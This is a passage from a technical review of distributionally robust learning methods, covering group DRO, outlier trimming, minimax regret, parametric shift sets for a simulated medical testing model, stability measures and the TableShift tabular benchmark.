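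These results are compatible with the theorems of Hu and colleagues. The classifier was linear in features from a fixed network, so it could fit some images better only by fitting others worse. A steeper loss puts more weight on hard images, and typed digits were probably among the hardest. The method helped because the hard examples resembled the target and mostly had correct labels, but the ambiguity set guarantees neither condition.

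In a second experiment, a classifier identified 120 breeds of dog from photographs. Robust training increased how often the right breed was among its top five guesses, from about 3% to 17% for the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Since the average improved too, Duchi and Namkoong suspect that part of the gain came from less overfitting. Accuracy on the breeds that ordinary training handled worst stopped improving beyond a radius of 10, which they attribute to the training being too conservative.

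They regard how to choose f and the radius as an open question, but suggest two methods. One is to sort the training data by outcome into five groups, hold out a fifth of each, and pick the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to use a small extra sample from a population known to be harder than average. In a simulation, 100 extra examples were enough to choose settings that worked well on an even harder group absent from training.

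Protection against larger shifts also takes more data. In Duchi and Namkoong's bound for chi-squared balls, the error is roughly proportional to the radius once the radius is large, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Keeping the same guarantee at twice the radius therefore takes about four times as many examples. The amount of data needed also depends on the function f. Halving the error takes about four times as much data if f grows like t² for large weights, but about eight times as much if f grows like t^1.5, which penalizes extreme weights less. A matching lower bound shows that the slower rate is unavoidable, because the worst case can depend on events so rare that few samples include them. The guarantee for the voting policies did not worsen with the radius, but it assumed more about the rewards.

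Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, point out that Duchi and Namkoong's argument fails for the plain error rate even with very simple classifiers, such as those that label one interval of numbers as positive. They derive bounds another way, but these shrink more slowly as examples are added. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) analyzes how many examples a learner needs for a low worst-case error rate. Such results matter for estimating the worst case, but they give no reason to prefer a different classifier, since an adversary does not change how classifiers rank by error rate.

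Protecting an unnamed group raises a further difficulty. If the group makes up 10% of the source, a target consisting entirely of that group has a chi-squared divergence of 9 from the source. Any chi-squared ball large enough to include this target also includes, for every classifier that is wrong on at least 10% of the source, a target on which that classifier is always wrong.

### Letting only the inputs shift

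Letting the adversary choose people by their inputs but not their outcomes shrinks the uncertainty set without naming groups. In *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong minimise the worst average loss over all subpopulations above a given size, assuming only covariate shift. The adversary then gains nothing from an example whose loss was high by chance, because the objective depends on the expected loss at that input.

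One example fits a line through the origin to V-shaped data. The right arm of the V has 85% of the points and a lot of random noise, while the left arm has 15% and no noise. Ordinary training fits the right arm and predicts badly on the left. An adversary that can weight each example freely mostly selects noisy points on the right, so robust training also predicts badly on the left. An adversary whose weights can depend only on the inputs selects places where the line itself fits badly, and the resulting flatter line is a compromise between the two arms.

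The expected loss at an input is hard to estimate if each input occurs only once. Asking several annotators to label the same item solves this, but a bank cannot observe the same applicant repaying several times. Duchi and colleagues instead assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the inputs, so that similar examples can replace repeated ones. In one version of their guarantee, the error with n examples and d input variables shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)). With ten variables, halving the error would take about 2,000 times as much data, though they found that the method did much better in practice.

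The method's assumption that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed can also be too optimistic. In predicting whether offenders will reoffend, for example, groups may differ in income or location. If the records omit these, people in different groups can have the same recorded inputs but different outcomes. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to allow a limited amount of this concept shift, but the user must then choose a second quantity again.

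### Group DRO

If the user can name the groups, the adversary needs no radius. In group DRO, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the named groups. The loss on a mixture is an average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the method reduces to

minimise over models θ: the maximum, over groups g, of the average loss of θ on group g

The set includes targets far from the training distribution, even ones made up of a single rare group, but they differ from it only in the proportions of the groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this approach on large networks, with groups defined so that misleading patterns in the data fail in some of them. In their Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795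 training images show them on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.

Each cell gives the average test accuracy, followed by the accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% |
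| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7%, 21.3% | 96.6%, 84.6% | 95.8%, 37.8% | 93.5%, 86.7% |
| Stopping early | 93.8%, 6.7% | 93.2%, 86.0% | 94.6%, 25.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The networks were large enough to fit every training image, including every blond man, so the training loss was close to zero in every group. A model with no loss in any group minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so the adversary has nothing to reweight. The network failed only on new images, because it had memorised the rare group instead of learning a pattern that generalises. On Waterbirds, group DRO did gain 17 points, even though both networks fitted all the training data.

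Regularisation, here a penalty or early stopping, prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the training method affects which groups it gets wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 36% of the worst group's training images right, compared with 98% for group DRO. Regularisation also brings training and test accuracy closer together, so group DRO's advantage on training images carries over to new ones. With ordinary training, the same penalty greatly reduced the worst group's test accuracy.

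Even then, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n to the loss of each group with n examples. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

Importance weighting with fixed weights is a simpler alternative to group DRO. Giving each group equal total weight did almost as well as group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. The fixed weights put too much weight on a rare group that was already easy to fit, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights to the losses during training.

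Later work has confirmed the need for regularisation. In *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 42% with a weak penalty and 85% with a strong one. The paper's own method reached 86% even with the weak penalty, but its average accuracy was almost 4 points lower than group DRO's. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that a low training loss on minority groups does not ensure accuracy on new data.

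Allowing every mixture of groups can be too cautious when some groups are tiny. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a medical dataset in which one group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans. With so little data, the adversary's weight can get stuck on one hard group. The paper therefore adds a KL penalty that pulls the group weights towards equality. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses validation data to learn how far the weights may depart from equality. Both methods restore a limit on the size of the shift, while still considering only mixtures of the groups.

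The opposite problem is that the data within a group may change. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) adds an ambiguity set within each group, and reports better worst-group accuracy than methods that allow for only one kind of change. None of these methods protects a group the user failed to name, unless it overlaps with the named ones.

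### Wrong labels and outliers

An adversary that is free to choose the weights puts more weight on examples with high losses, which can include mislabeled ones. Suppose a classifier always predicts the true label, but 5% of the records are mislabeled. Under a chi-squared limit of 1, the adversary can raise the measured error from 5% to 27% by giving each mislabeled record a weight of 5.4. Training then pushes the model to reproduce the wrong labels.

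In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Robust training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training records that an ordinary model fitted worst, robust training became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then made ordinary training only slightly worse but robust training much worse.

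The proposed fix, DORO, drops the small fraction of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies the worst-case reweighting to the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, on CelebA with 16 groups, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that may be toxic.

| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
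| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Some of these differences are within the margin of error. Robust training helped most on CelebA, but average accuracy there fell from 95% with ordinary training to 83% with CVaR.

On CelebA, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so CVaR would have to focus on the worst 0.8% of examples to give a guarantee for that group. The best results came from focusing on a much larger fraction, about 25% with DORO. The uncertainty set needed for the guarantee was too large to be useful because it gave the adversary too much freedom.

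Trimming involves a trade-off because a high loss can come from a wrong label or from a member of a rare group that the model has not yet learned to classify. As Zhai and colleagues trimmed more examples, worst-group accuracy rose, peaked at 0.5% trimmed, and then fell. They used validation data with group labels to choose such settings, and found no satisfactory way to choose them without those labels. Group DRO is less exposed to stray errors because the adversary can't upweight individual records, but it would still give more weight to a small group with many wrong labels.

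Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue for treating contamination and distribution shift separately, because contamination enters the data before training and the shift comes afterwards. A sound method should therefore reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when the radius is zero, and to DRO when the data are clean. They avoid f-divergences, which amplify extreme examples, and use a Wasserstein ball with losses that cannot grow too fast. If an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the data, their method estimates the true worst-case loss with an error proportional to √ε. The guarantee covers linear prediction rules with convex losses, so it does not apply to the networks that Zhai and colleagues trained on images and text.

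### Minimax regret

Some groups are hard to predict however good the model is. If the best possible error is 30% in one group, group DRO will keep working on that group even when it could cut another group's error from 20% to 5%. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing models by their regret, which is another name for excess loss:

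minimise over models θ: the maximum, over targets Q, of (loss of θ on Q − lowest loss of any allowed model on Q)

The subtraction removes the part of the loss that no allowed model could avoid. In the paper's example, the outcome is always 0.1 in the first target and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, first target | Loss, second target | Largest loss | Largest regret |
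|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 to save 0.03 on the noisy target, and gives up 0.21 on the predictable one. Minimax regret chooses 0.3.

The same effect occurs in the two-group example, where the unavoidable loss is largest when group B's share is one half. A DRO learner guarding against shares from 10% to 30% therefore chose 0.3, the noisiest end of the range. Minimax regret picks the midpoint, 0.2, which limits the excess loss to 0.01 across the range, compared with 0.04 for DRO's choice. If the learner has misjudged the range and the share rises to 90%, the excess loss is 0.49 for 0.2 and 0.36 for 0.3.

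Minimax regret can also select a poor model, as Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge. Suppose three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 on one target and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Minimax regret selects the second model, because its maximum regret, 0.5, is the smallest. DRO selects the third, which is only 0.01 worse than the second on the first target and 0.5 better on the other. Minimax regret passes over the third model because regret on the first target is measured against the first model, whose loss there is far lower than the others'. A model that overfits one group could distort the comparison in the same way.

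Minimax regret is also harder to compute, because the learner needs the lowest achievable loss for every target in the set. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of targets, so it suits a short list of groups better than a ball of distributions.

In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) removed this obstacle for linear regression by rewriting the problem for a Wasserstein ball as a single convex minimisation. They also showed that as the shift becomes very small, DRO and many simpler methods achieve the best possible rate of excess loss. For a shift of fixed size, DRO still achieves this rate in some problems, but in others its excess loss is too high by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. Minimax regret and ordinary least squares with a suitable penalty on the size of the coefficients attain the best rate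 in those cases too.

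## Testing a medical model against changes in how tests are ordered

Doctors usually order a laboratory test because they suspect an illness, so the order itself helps predict illness, whatever the result. A model that has learned this pattern at one hospital can lose accuracy at another where doctors order tests more or less readily. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) use this case in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* to show how a developer can find a trained model's worst-case loss when only one part of the data-generating process is likely to change.

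In the simulated hospital, half the patients are ill. Doctors test 73% of the ill patients and 27% of the healthy ones. Test results average 0.5 for ill patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model predicts that every untested patient is healthy. For tested patients, it considers both the result and the doctor's decision to order the test, so it predicts illness for any result above −1. These settings imply the following accuracy for each kind of patient.

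| Patient | Predictions that are correct |
|---|---|
| Ill and tested | 93% |
| Ill and untested | 0% |
| Healthy and tested | 31% |
| Healthy and untested | 100% |

Overall, the model is correct for 75% of patients. Testing more patients who are ill would raise this figure, and testing more who are healthy would lower it.

A change in testing policy alters how a model's inputs relate to the label, so it is not a covariate shift. If doctors cut testing from 50% of patients to 30%, testing both ill and healthy patients less often, the probability that an untested patient is ill rises from 27% to about 37%. An ambiguity set that allows only covariate shift would exclude this change.

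### Shifting one mechanism

Thams and colleagues divide the process that generates the data into steps. Here the steps are whether a patient is ill, whether a doctor orders a test, and what the result is. The developer chooses which steps may change and describes the change with a formula whose parameter, δ, is zero when nothing changes. (In the voting case, δ stood for a radius.) A parametric robustness set contains the distributions produced by every δ within chosen limits, while the other steps stay the same.

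For testing, the formula adds δ to the log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. In the source, the log-odds of a test are 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, so

log-odds of testing an ill patient = 1 + δ_ill

log-odds of testing a healthy patient = −1 + δ_healthy

Log-odds put changes on a comparable scale. Adding 10 percentage points to a probability is a modest change at 60% but a drastic one at 0.01%. Doctors can think in terms of the overall testing rate instead, because if the log-odds of testing change by the same δ in both groups, each value of δ corresponds to exactly one overall rate. For example, a δ of −1.05 for both groups reduces the overall rate from 50% to 30%, with tests for 49% of ill patients and 11% of healthy ones.

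A structured ambiguity set holds some features of the data-generating process fixed and lets others vary. Parametric robustness sets are one kind, and sets that change only the proportions of named groups are another. Sutter and colleagues build a third kind from known facts about the target, and the radius of these sets has to cover only sampling error.

### Estimating the loss and finding the worst shift

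The developer estimates the loss for a given δ by reweighting the source records. Each patient's weight is the new probability of their testing status divided by the old one. When δ is −1.05 for both groups, ill patients get a weight of 0.67 if they had a test and 1.91 if they did not. Healthy patients get 0.42 and 1.21. The weighted accuracy is 69%. The bank could use the same importance weighting, but here the weights come from an assumed shift and require no target data. The developer needs the model's loss on each source record and an estimate of how likely doctors were to order each test, but does not have to model the other steps.

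Finding the worst δ is harder. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and the weighted loss can have several peaks, so no fast method is known that always finds the highest one. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the source with a quadratic. For a single δ applied to both groups, it is

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g · δ + ½ · H · δ²

The slope g and the curvature H come from source data without any reweighting. To find g, the developer takes the error rate of tested patients minus that of untested patients within each group, multiplies it by p(1 − p), where p is the group's testing rate, and averages over the groups:

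g = ½ · 0.197 · (0.07 − 1) + ½ · 0.197 · (0.69 − 0) ≈ −0.024

A negative slope means that a small increase in testing slightly lowers the error rate. The curvature, which uses p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) in place of p(1 − p), is about 0.074. At δ = −1.05, the quadratic approximation predicts 68% accuracy, close to the true 69%. It also correctly predicts that cutting testing does more harm than increasing it by the same amount. At δ = −4, however, it predicts 6% accuracy, while the true figure is 52%. The paper's bound on the approximation error grows at least as fast as the square of δ.

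If δ has many components, g becomes a list of slopes and H a table of curvatures. Fast algorithms can find the highest point of the quadratic within a fixed distance of zero, even if the quadratic curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces based on CelebA. The 31 components of δ controlled how common eight attributes, such as baldness and lipstick, were among different kinds of people. Because the images were artificial, the researchers could check their estimates by generating faces from any shifted distribution. They repeated the search on 100 samples of 1,000 images, comparing the quadratic with a direct search for the δ that maximised the reweighted loss. The classifier was 91.2% accurate with no shift.

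| Largest allowed size of δ | Accuracy under the quadratic's worst shift | Quadratic's estimate of it | Reweighted estimate of it | Accuracy under the direct search's worst shift | Direct search's estimate of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

When the shift's size was limited to 2, the quadratic found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the direct search. The direct search greatly overestimated the harm, probably because it tends to select values of δ where noise in the weights inflates the estimated loss. Finding the shift with the quadratic and then estimating its effect by reweighting was the most reliable combination, although the direct search found more harmful shifts at a size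 of 10.

The search also identifies what the classifier depends on. In one typical result, the worst shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and cut the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

### Comparison with more general sets

Cutting testing from 50% to 30% produces a distribution with a KL divergence of about 0.10 from the source. A KL ball of that radius includes this distribution, on which the medical model's accuracy is 69%, but it also includes one on which accuracy is only 54%. As with free reweighting, the adversary can raise the share of misclassified patients even if no hospital could have that mix of patients.

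Restricting the adversary to changing testing decisions helps only if the developer also limits how those decisions can change. Thams and colleagues consider three versions of the set of allowed changes.

| Allowed changes in testing | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Doctors test every healthy patient and no ill ones | 16% |
| δ_ill and δ_healthy differ by at most 1 | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
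| The same δ for both, with the overall rate falling by at most 20 points | Doctors test 49% of ill patients and 11% of healthy ones | 69% |

They suggest that developers show each worst case to medical experts, who can reject it as unrealistic and explain why. The developer then tightens the limits and repeats the search. A radius gives experts no similar way to rule out an unrealistic case. In a method that Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria published in 2021, the user instead chooses a fraction, such as 20%, and the adversary picks the worst fifth of the ill patients and the worst fifth of the healthy ones. Because 27% of ill patients are untested, even this moderate fraction lets the adversary pick only untested ill patients. If it also picks only tested healthy patients, the result is the first row of the table. Expert review has a weakness too. Each round of tightening can only raise the reported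 accuracy, so a developer who wants a good figure has a reason to continue.

Another response to unstable testing policies is to train a model that ignores tests. In a version of the simulation that includes patients' ages, Thams and colleagues compared the full model with one that used only age. The age-only model had the same loss under every testing policy, but it did better than the full model only when testing fell substantially. Across uniform δ between −1.5 and 1.5, the full model's worst loss was lower than the age-only model's loss. A developer who is confident that testing will stay in that range would be too conservative if they discarded the tests.

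### When a wider ball brings more caution

In *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) give an example where the two kinds of set diverge as the shift grows. A decision-maker sees a number z, chooses x between −1 and 1, and pays c · x, where the unit cost c is z plus random noise. The aim is to minimise the 80th percentile of the payment. When z is well above zero, c is almost certainly positive, so x = −1 brings in money. When z is near zero, the sign of c is uncertain, and the cautious choice is x = 0, which costs nothing.

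The mean of z is 0 in the source and s in the target. This is a covariate shift, because c is still z plus the same noise. A decision-maker who knows this can keep using the source rule. If z and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the rule is to choose 0 only when z is within 0.84 of zero, which happens less often as s grows.

The alternative is a ball of distributions in which the averages of c and z can each move in any direction. To include the target, the ball must have a radius of √2 · s. It then also includes distributions in which c has risen and z has fallen, so a given z no longer indicates the same c. Widening the ball to cover a covariate shift therefore also allows an equally large concept shift, and the decision-maker becomes unsure of the sign of c even when z is far from zero. The table gives the probability of the cautious choice.

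| Shift s | Set that uses the covariate-shift structure | Ball wide enough to include the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | 12% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% |

The last column uses the paper's formula, which lets the average c for a given z move by 1.41 · s. The ball as defined allows a move of 2 · s, which would make the cautious choice even more likely, for example 97% at a shift of 1.

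Cai and colleagues estimate importance weights from unlabelled target inputs, then widen a range of predicted costs until it contains 80% of the weighted source records. In a simulation with eight inputs, the ranges contained the true cost 83% of the time in the target. Without the weights, they contained it only 42% of the time, and the decision-maker chose 0 less often only because the narrow ranges understated the uncertainty.

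### When the assumed mechanism is wrong

Suppose the new hospital replaces its doctors' judgement with random screening and tests half of all patients, ill or healthy. The overall testing rate stays at 50%, so anyone monitoring it sees no change. But test orders are no longer related to illness, and the model's accuracy drops from 75% to 56%. The developer who assumed a uniform change in testing had reported a worst case of 69%. Tighter limits on δ would have made the reported worst case even more overoptimistic, and wider limits would have helped only by accident.

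The screening policy's KL divergence from the source is about 0.12, slightly more than the 0.10 for the cut in testing. The KL ball of radius 0.10 therefore does not contain the screening policy, but its worst-case accuracy of 54% is still below the true accuracy under that policy. Some of the general ball's excess caution thus protects against a wrong assumption about how the data will change.

Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure can be misleading if the specified shifts omit important real ones. Their method also requires data on the variables that change. In the face experiment, it could vary how many people wear glasses but not what a photograph of a person with glasses looks like, so a new camera would fall outside the set of shifts. Cai and colleagues' guarantee similarly depends on the weights. The stated probability that the range contains the true loss can be off by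 up to the total variation distance between the target distribution implied by the weights and the real one.

### A separate allowance for each feature

A developer who does not want to assume any feature is fixed can let all of them shift, but some more easily than others. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, do this with a Wasserstein ball that weights changes in each feature separately. They consider shifts that change the inputs for people with a given label but not how frequent each label is. In one of their examples, rewording a question in a survey used to predict homelessness changes the answers but not who becomes homeless.

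For each feature with a fixed set of possible values, the user estimates the probability ρ that a person's recorded value will stay the same. If the feature has k possible values, the cost of changing it is

cost = log(ρ · (k − 1) / (1 − ρ))

For a numerical feature, the user states how likely a change is to stay within a given interval. Suppose the user is 70% sure that the record of whether a patient had a test will stay the same, and 99% sure that the patient's recorded sex will. The costs of changing them are then 0.85 and 4.6. With a radius of 0.22, the adversary could alter the test record for about 26% of patients, the recorded sex for about 5%, or a mix of both with the same total cost.

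Sun and colleagues trained models on 13 public datasets and evaluated each on 5,000 randomly altered test sets. Models with separate costs for each feature had ranking scores up to 18% higher on average, and up to 48% higher in the worst test set, than a robust model that gave all features equal costs. A very small radius gave little protection, and a very large one made performance worse. The researchers chose the equal-cost model's radius by cross-validation on unshifted data, which tends to favour a small radius, so part of the separate-cost models' advantage may come from a better choice of radius.

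The advantage largely persisted when the user's probabilities were wrong by up to 0.2. But in those experiments, only the amount of change differed from the user's estimate. The changes still affected each feature independently and had no preferred direction. The experiments therefore do not cover a mistake like the one about screening, where the probability of ordering a medical test changes in opposite directions for ill and healthy patients.

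### The smallest shift that breaks the model

All these sets need a limit on the size of the shift. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, ask the reverse question: if the user states an acceptable loss, what is the smallest shift that would exceed it? They define the stability of a model at a threshold y as

stability = the smallest KL(Q, P) over distributions Q with E_Q[loss] ≥ y

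where P is the source. A higher value means that a larger shift is needed to push the average loss up to y. The calculation reduces to a search over one number, as it did for the voting policies:

stability = the maximum, over λ ≥ 0, of λ · y − log E_P[exp(λ · loss)]

The user does not have to state a plausible radius, which Namkoong and colleagues regard as the hardest choice in robust methods. A hospital may find it easier to say how many wrong predictions it can tolerate. Robust satisficing also starts from an acceptable loss, but uses it to choose a decision, whereas stability evaluates an existing model.

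If the hospital in the earlier example needs an accuracy of at least 60%, the model's stability is about 0.05. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, stability ranks models in the same order as an ordinary test, which is the limitation Hu and colleagues found in free reweighting. Namkoong and colleagues avoid this limitation in their health application by letting only a few core features shift. They replace each person's loss with the average error among people who share the same core features, and a separate model has to estimate that average.

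The application predicts whether low-income people had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks, using 396 features from an American health survey. The researchers trained three models on 2015 data and allowed shifts in ten core features, including working hours, public insurance and home visits by health workers. They set the threshold at an error rate of 44%, about three times that of the best model.

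| Model | Error rate on 2015 data | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees built in sequence) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest (decision trees built separately) | 15.3% | 0.71 |

LightGBM had the lowest error rate but also the lowest stability, and it was still the least stable at other thresholds from 28% to 50%. On survey data from later years, up to 2018, its accuracy fell substantially while the accuracy of the other two models held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot over time. The stability measure was less informative about the other two models, which performed similarly in later years despite their large difference in stability.

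Stability against severe failures is also harder to estimate, because it depends on rare cases with very high losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, when losses have no upper limit, every method needs much more data as the threshold rises.

A stability of 0.64 does not show whether the model is safe to use. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which an unrecorded cause could have explained away the link only if it had been implausibly strong, and scientists had to judge what was plausible from what they knew about the disease. For the health models, an analyst could measure how much the core features shifted between earlier surveys. If the typical divergence was 0.05, a stability of 0.64 would be reassuring, but if it was 0.6, the model would have little margin. This comparison still treats all shifts of the same size alike, although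 a change in home visits could harm LightGBM far more than an equally large change in working hours.

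## Robust training on real shifts in tabular data

Most of the tests described so far used shifts that researchers created by drawing a biased sample or altering the data. Such shifts often have the form that the robust method assumes. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares methods on shifts already present in real records. TableShift has 15 tasks with tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Each task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a person, a hospital stay or a college. The table shows five of the tasks and how much accuracy a well-tuned model built from decision trees loses from source to target.

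| What the model predicts | Source | Target | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil answers the next question correctly | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 34.5 points |
| Whether a borrower falls behind on a home equity loan | People with a good outside credit rating | People with a poor one | 22.6 points |
| Whether someone on a low income has public health insurance | People without a disability | People with one | 14.5 points |
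| Whether a diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Patients from 20 other admission routes | Patients from the emergency room | 5.9 points |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Other American regions | New England | 1.3 points |

Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned tree models lost accuracy. Where several splits seemed plausible, they tried them all and kept the one that reduced accuracy most. For sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, splitting the records by hospital caused no loss, so they trained on patients' first 47 hours in intensive care and tested on later hours. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to compare methods under harmful shifts, but not to estimate how often a change of hospital or region reduces accuracy.

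They compared 19 methods. The ordinary ones included neural networks and three programs that build decision trees in sequence (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). The robust ones included both DRO with free reweighting and group DRO, whose groups were parts of the source, such as regions or hospital admission routes. Six "domain generalisation" methods searched for patterns that hold across all parts of the source. Group DRO and these six methods need a source with several parts, which only ten of the tasks have.

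Gardner and colleagues gave each method 100 tuning trials per task. They kept the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out source data, then measured accuracy on separate test records from the source and the target. They used no target data before the final test.

### Accuracy on the source and the target

No robust method consistently beat the ordinary tree models. Gardner and colleagues report weak evidence that some robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but only by lowering source accuracy. This narrowing largely disappears when the methods are compared on the same tasks. The published averages for ordinary methods include the task about pupils' answers, which has by far the largest gap. The averages for group DRO and domain generalisation leave that task out because its 700 schools made training impractical. The table averages the published results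 over the nine tasks that all these methods completed.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 points |
| LightGBM | 84.7% | 80.3% | 4.4 points |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 points |
| The same kind of network with DRO | 83.3% | 79.4% | 3.9 points |
| The same kind of network with group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 points |
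| CORAL (domain generalisation) | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 points |
| VREx (domain generalisation) | 78.6% | 72.0% | 6.6 points |

On average across these nine tasks, neither form of DRO did better on the target than the ordinary network. The differences were larger on some tasks outside the nine. DRO raised the network's target accuracy from 61.2% to 64.7% on the insurance task, but lowered it from 58.3% to 41.6% on a task about high blood pressure.

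A model that predicted that nobody in the target has high blood pressure would also score exactly 41.6%. Scores that match a constant prediction are common in the benchmark. On the task of identifying children with high blood lead levels, every method scored 97.1% on the source and 92.0% on the target, the same as always answering "no". On the home equity task, eight of the 12 methods, including DRO and XGBoost, matched a model that predicts every borrower will keep up with payments. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes, and on these tasks it could not have shown a benefit from robustness.

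These scores also help explain why the gap was larger where label frequencies had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). When the share of "yes" labels rises, the accuracy of a model that always answers "no" falls by the same amount. In all 15 tasks, the label that was rarer in the source became more common in the target. Selecting harmful splits probably contributed to this, since a split that made the rare label rarer would often have raised accuracy.

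To check whether Group DRO would do better with a stronger model, Gardner and colleagues combined it with three other neural networks on five tasks. It raised target accuracy in four of the 15 comparisons, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in four. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. On the task about colleges' completion rates, one network's target accuracy varied between 83.0% and 85.9% when the tuning was repeated with new random seeds.

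### Inputs or the relation of label to input

If the relation between inputs and labels has changed (concept shift), a model that fits the source well can be wrong about the target no matter how the training data is reweighted. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the performance loss on real tabular data comes from concept shift and how much from covariate shift.

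They used a decomposition from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It needs labelled records from both places, and compares them on a shared mix of inputs that are reasonably common in each. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and target, the shared mix gives x a weight proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose employees make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and everyone else is self-employed. A model is wrong about 10% of employees in both places, but its error on the self-employed is 20% in the source and 30% in the target. The shared mix is half employees and half self-employed. The error then rises in three steps:

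- from 12% to 15% when the source inputs change to the shared mix (covariate shift)
- from 15% to 20% when target labels replace source labels (concept shift)
- from 20% to 26% when the shared mix changes to the target inputs (covariate shift)

Concept shift accounts for 5 of the 14 points. This figure depends on the mix of inputs, since the same change in labels would add 2 points with the source's inputs and 8 with the target's.

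Liu and colleagues applied this method to census records from several US states, and to traffic and taxi data. In 169 pairs of places or years, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of those pairs, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop. They suggest that tabular records often lack variables that affect the outcome, whereas a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it.

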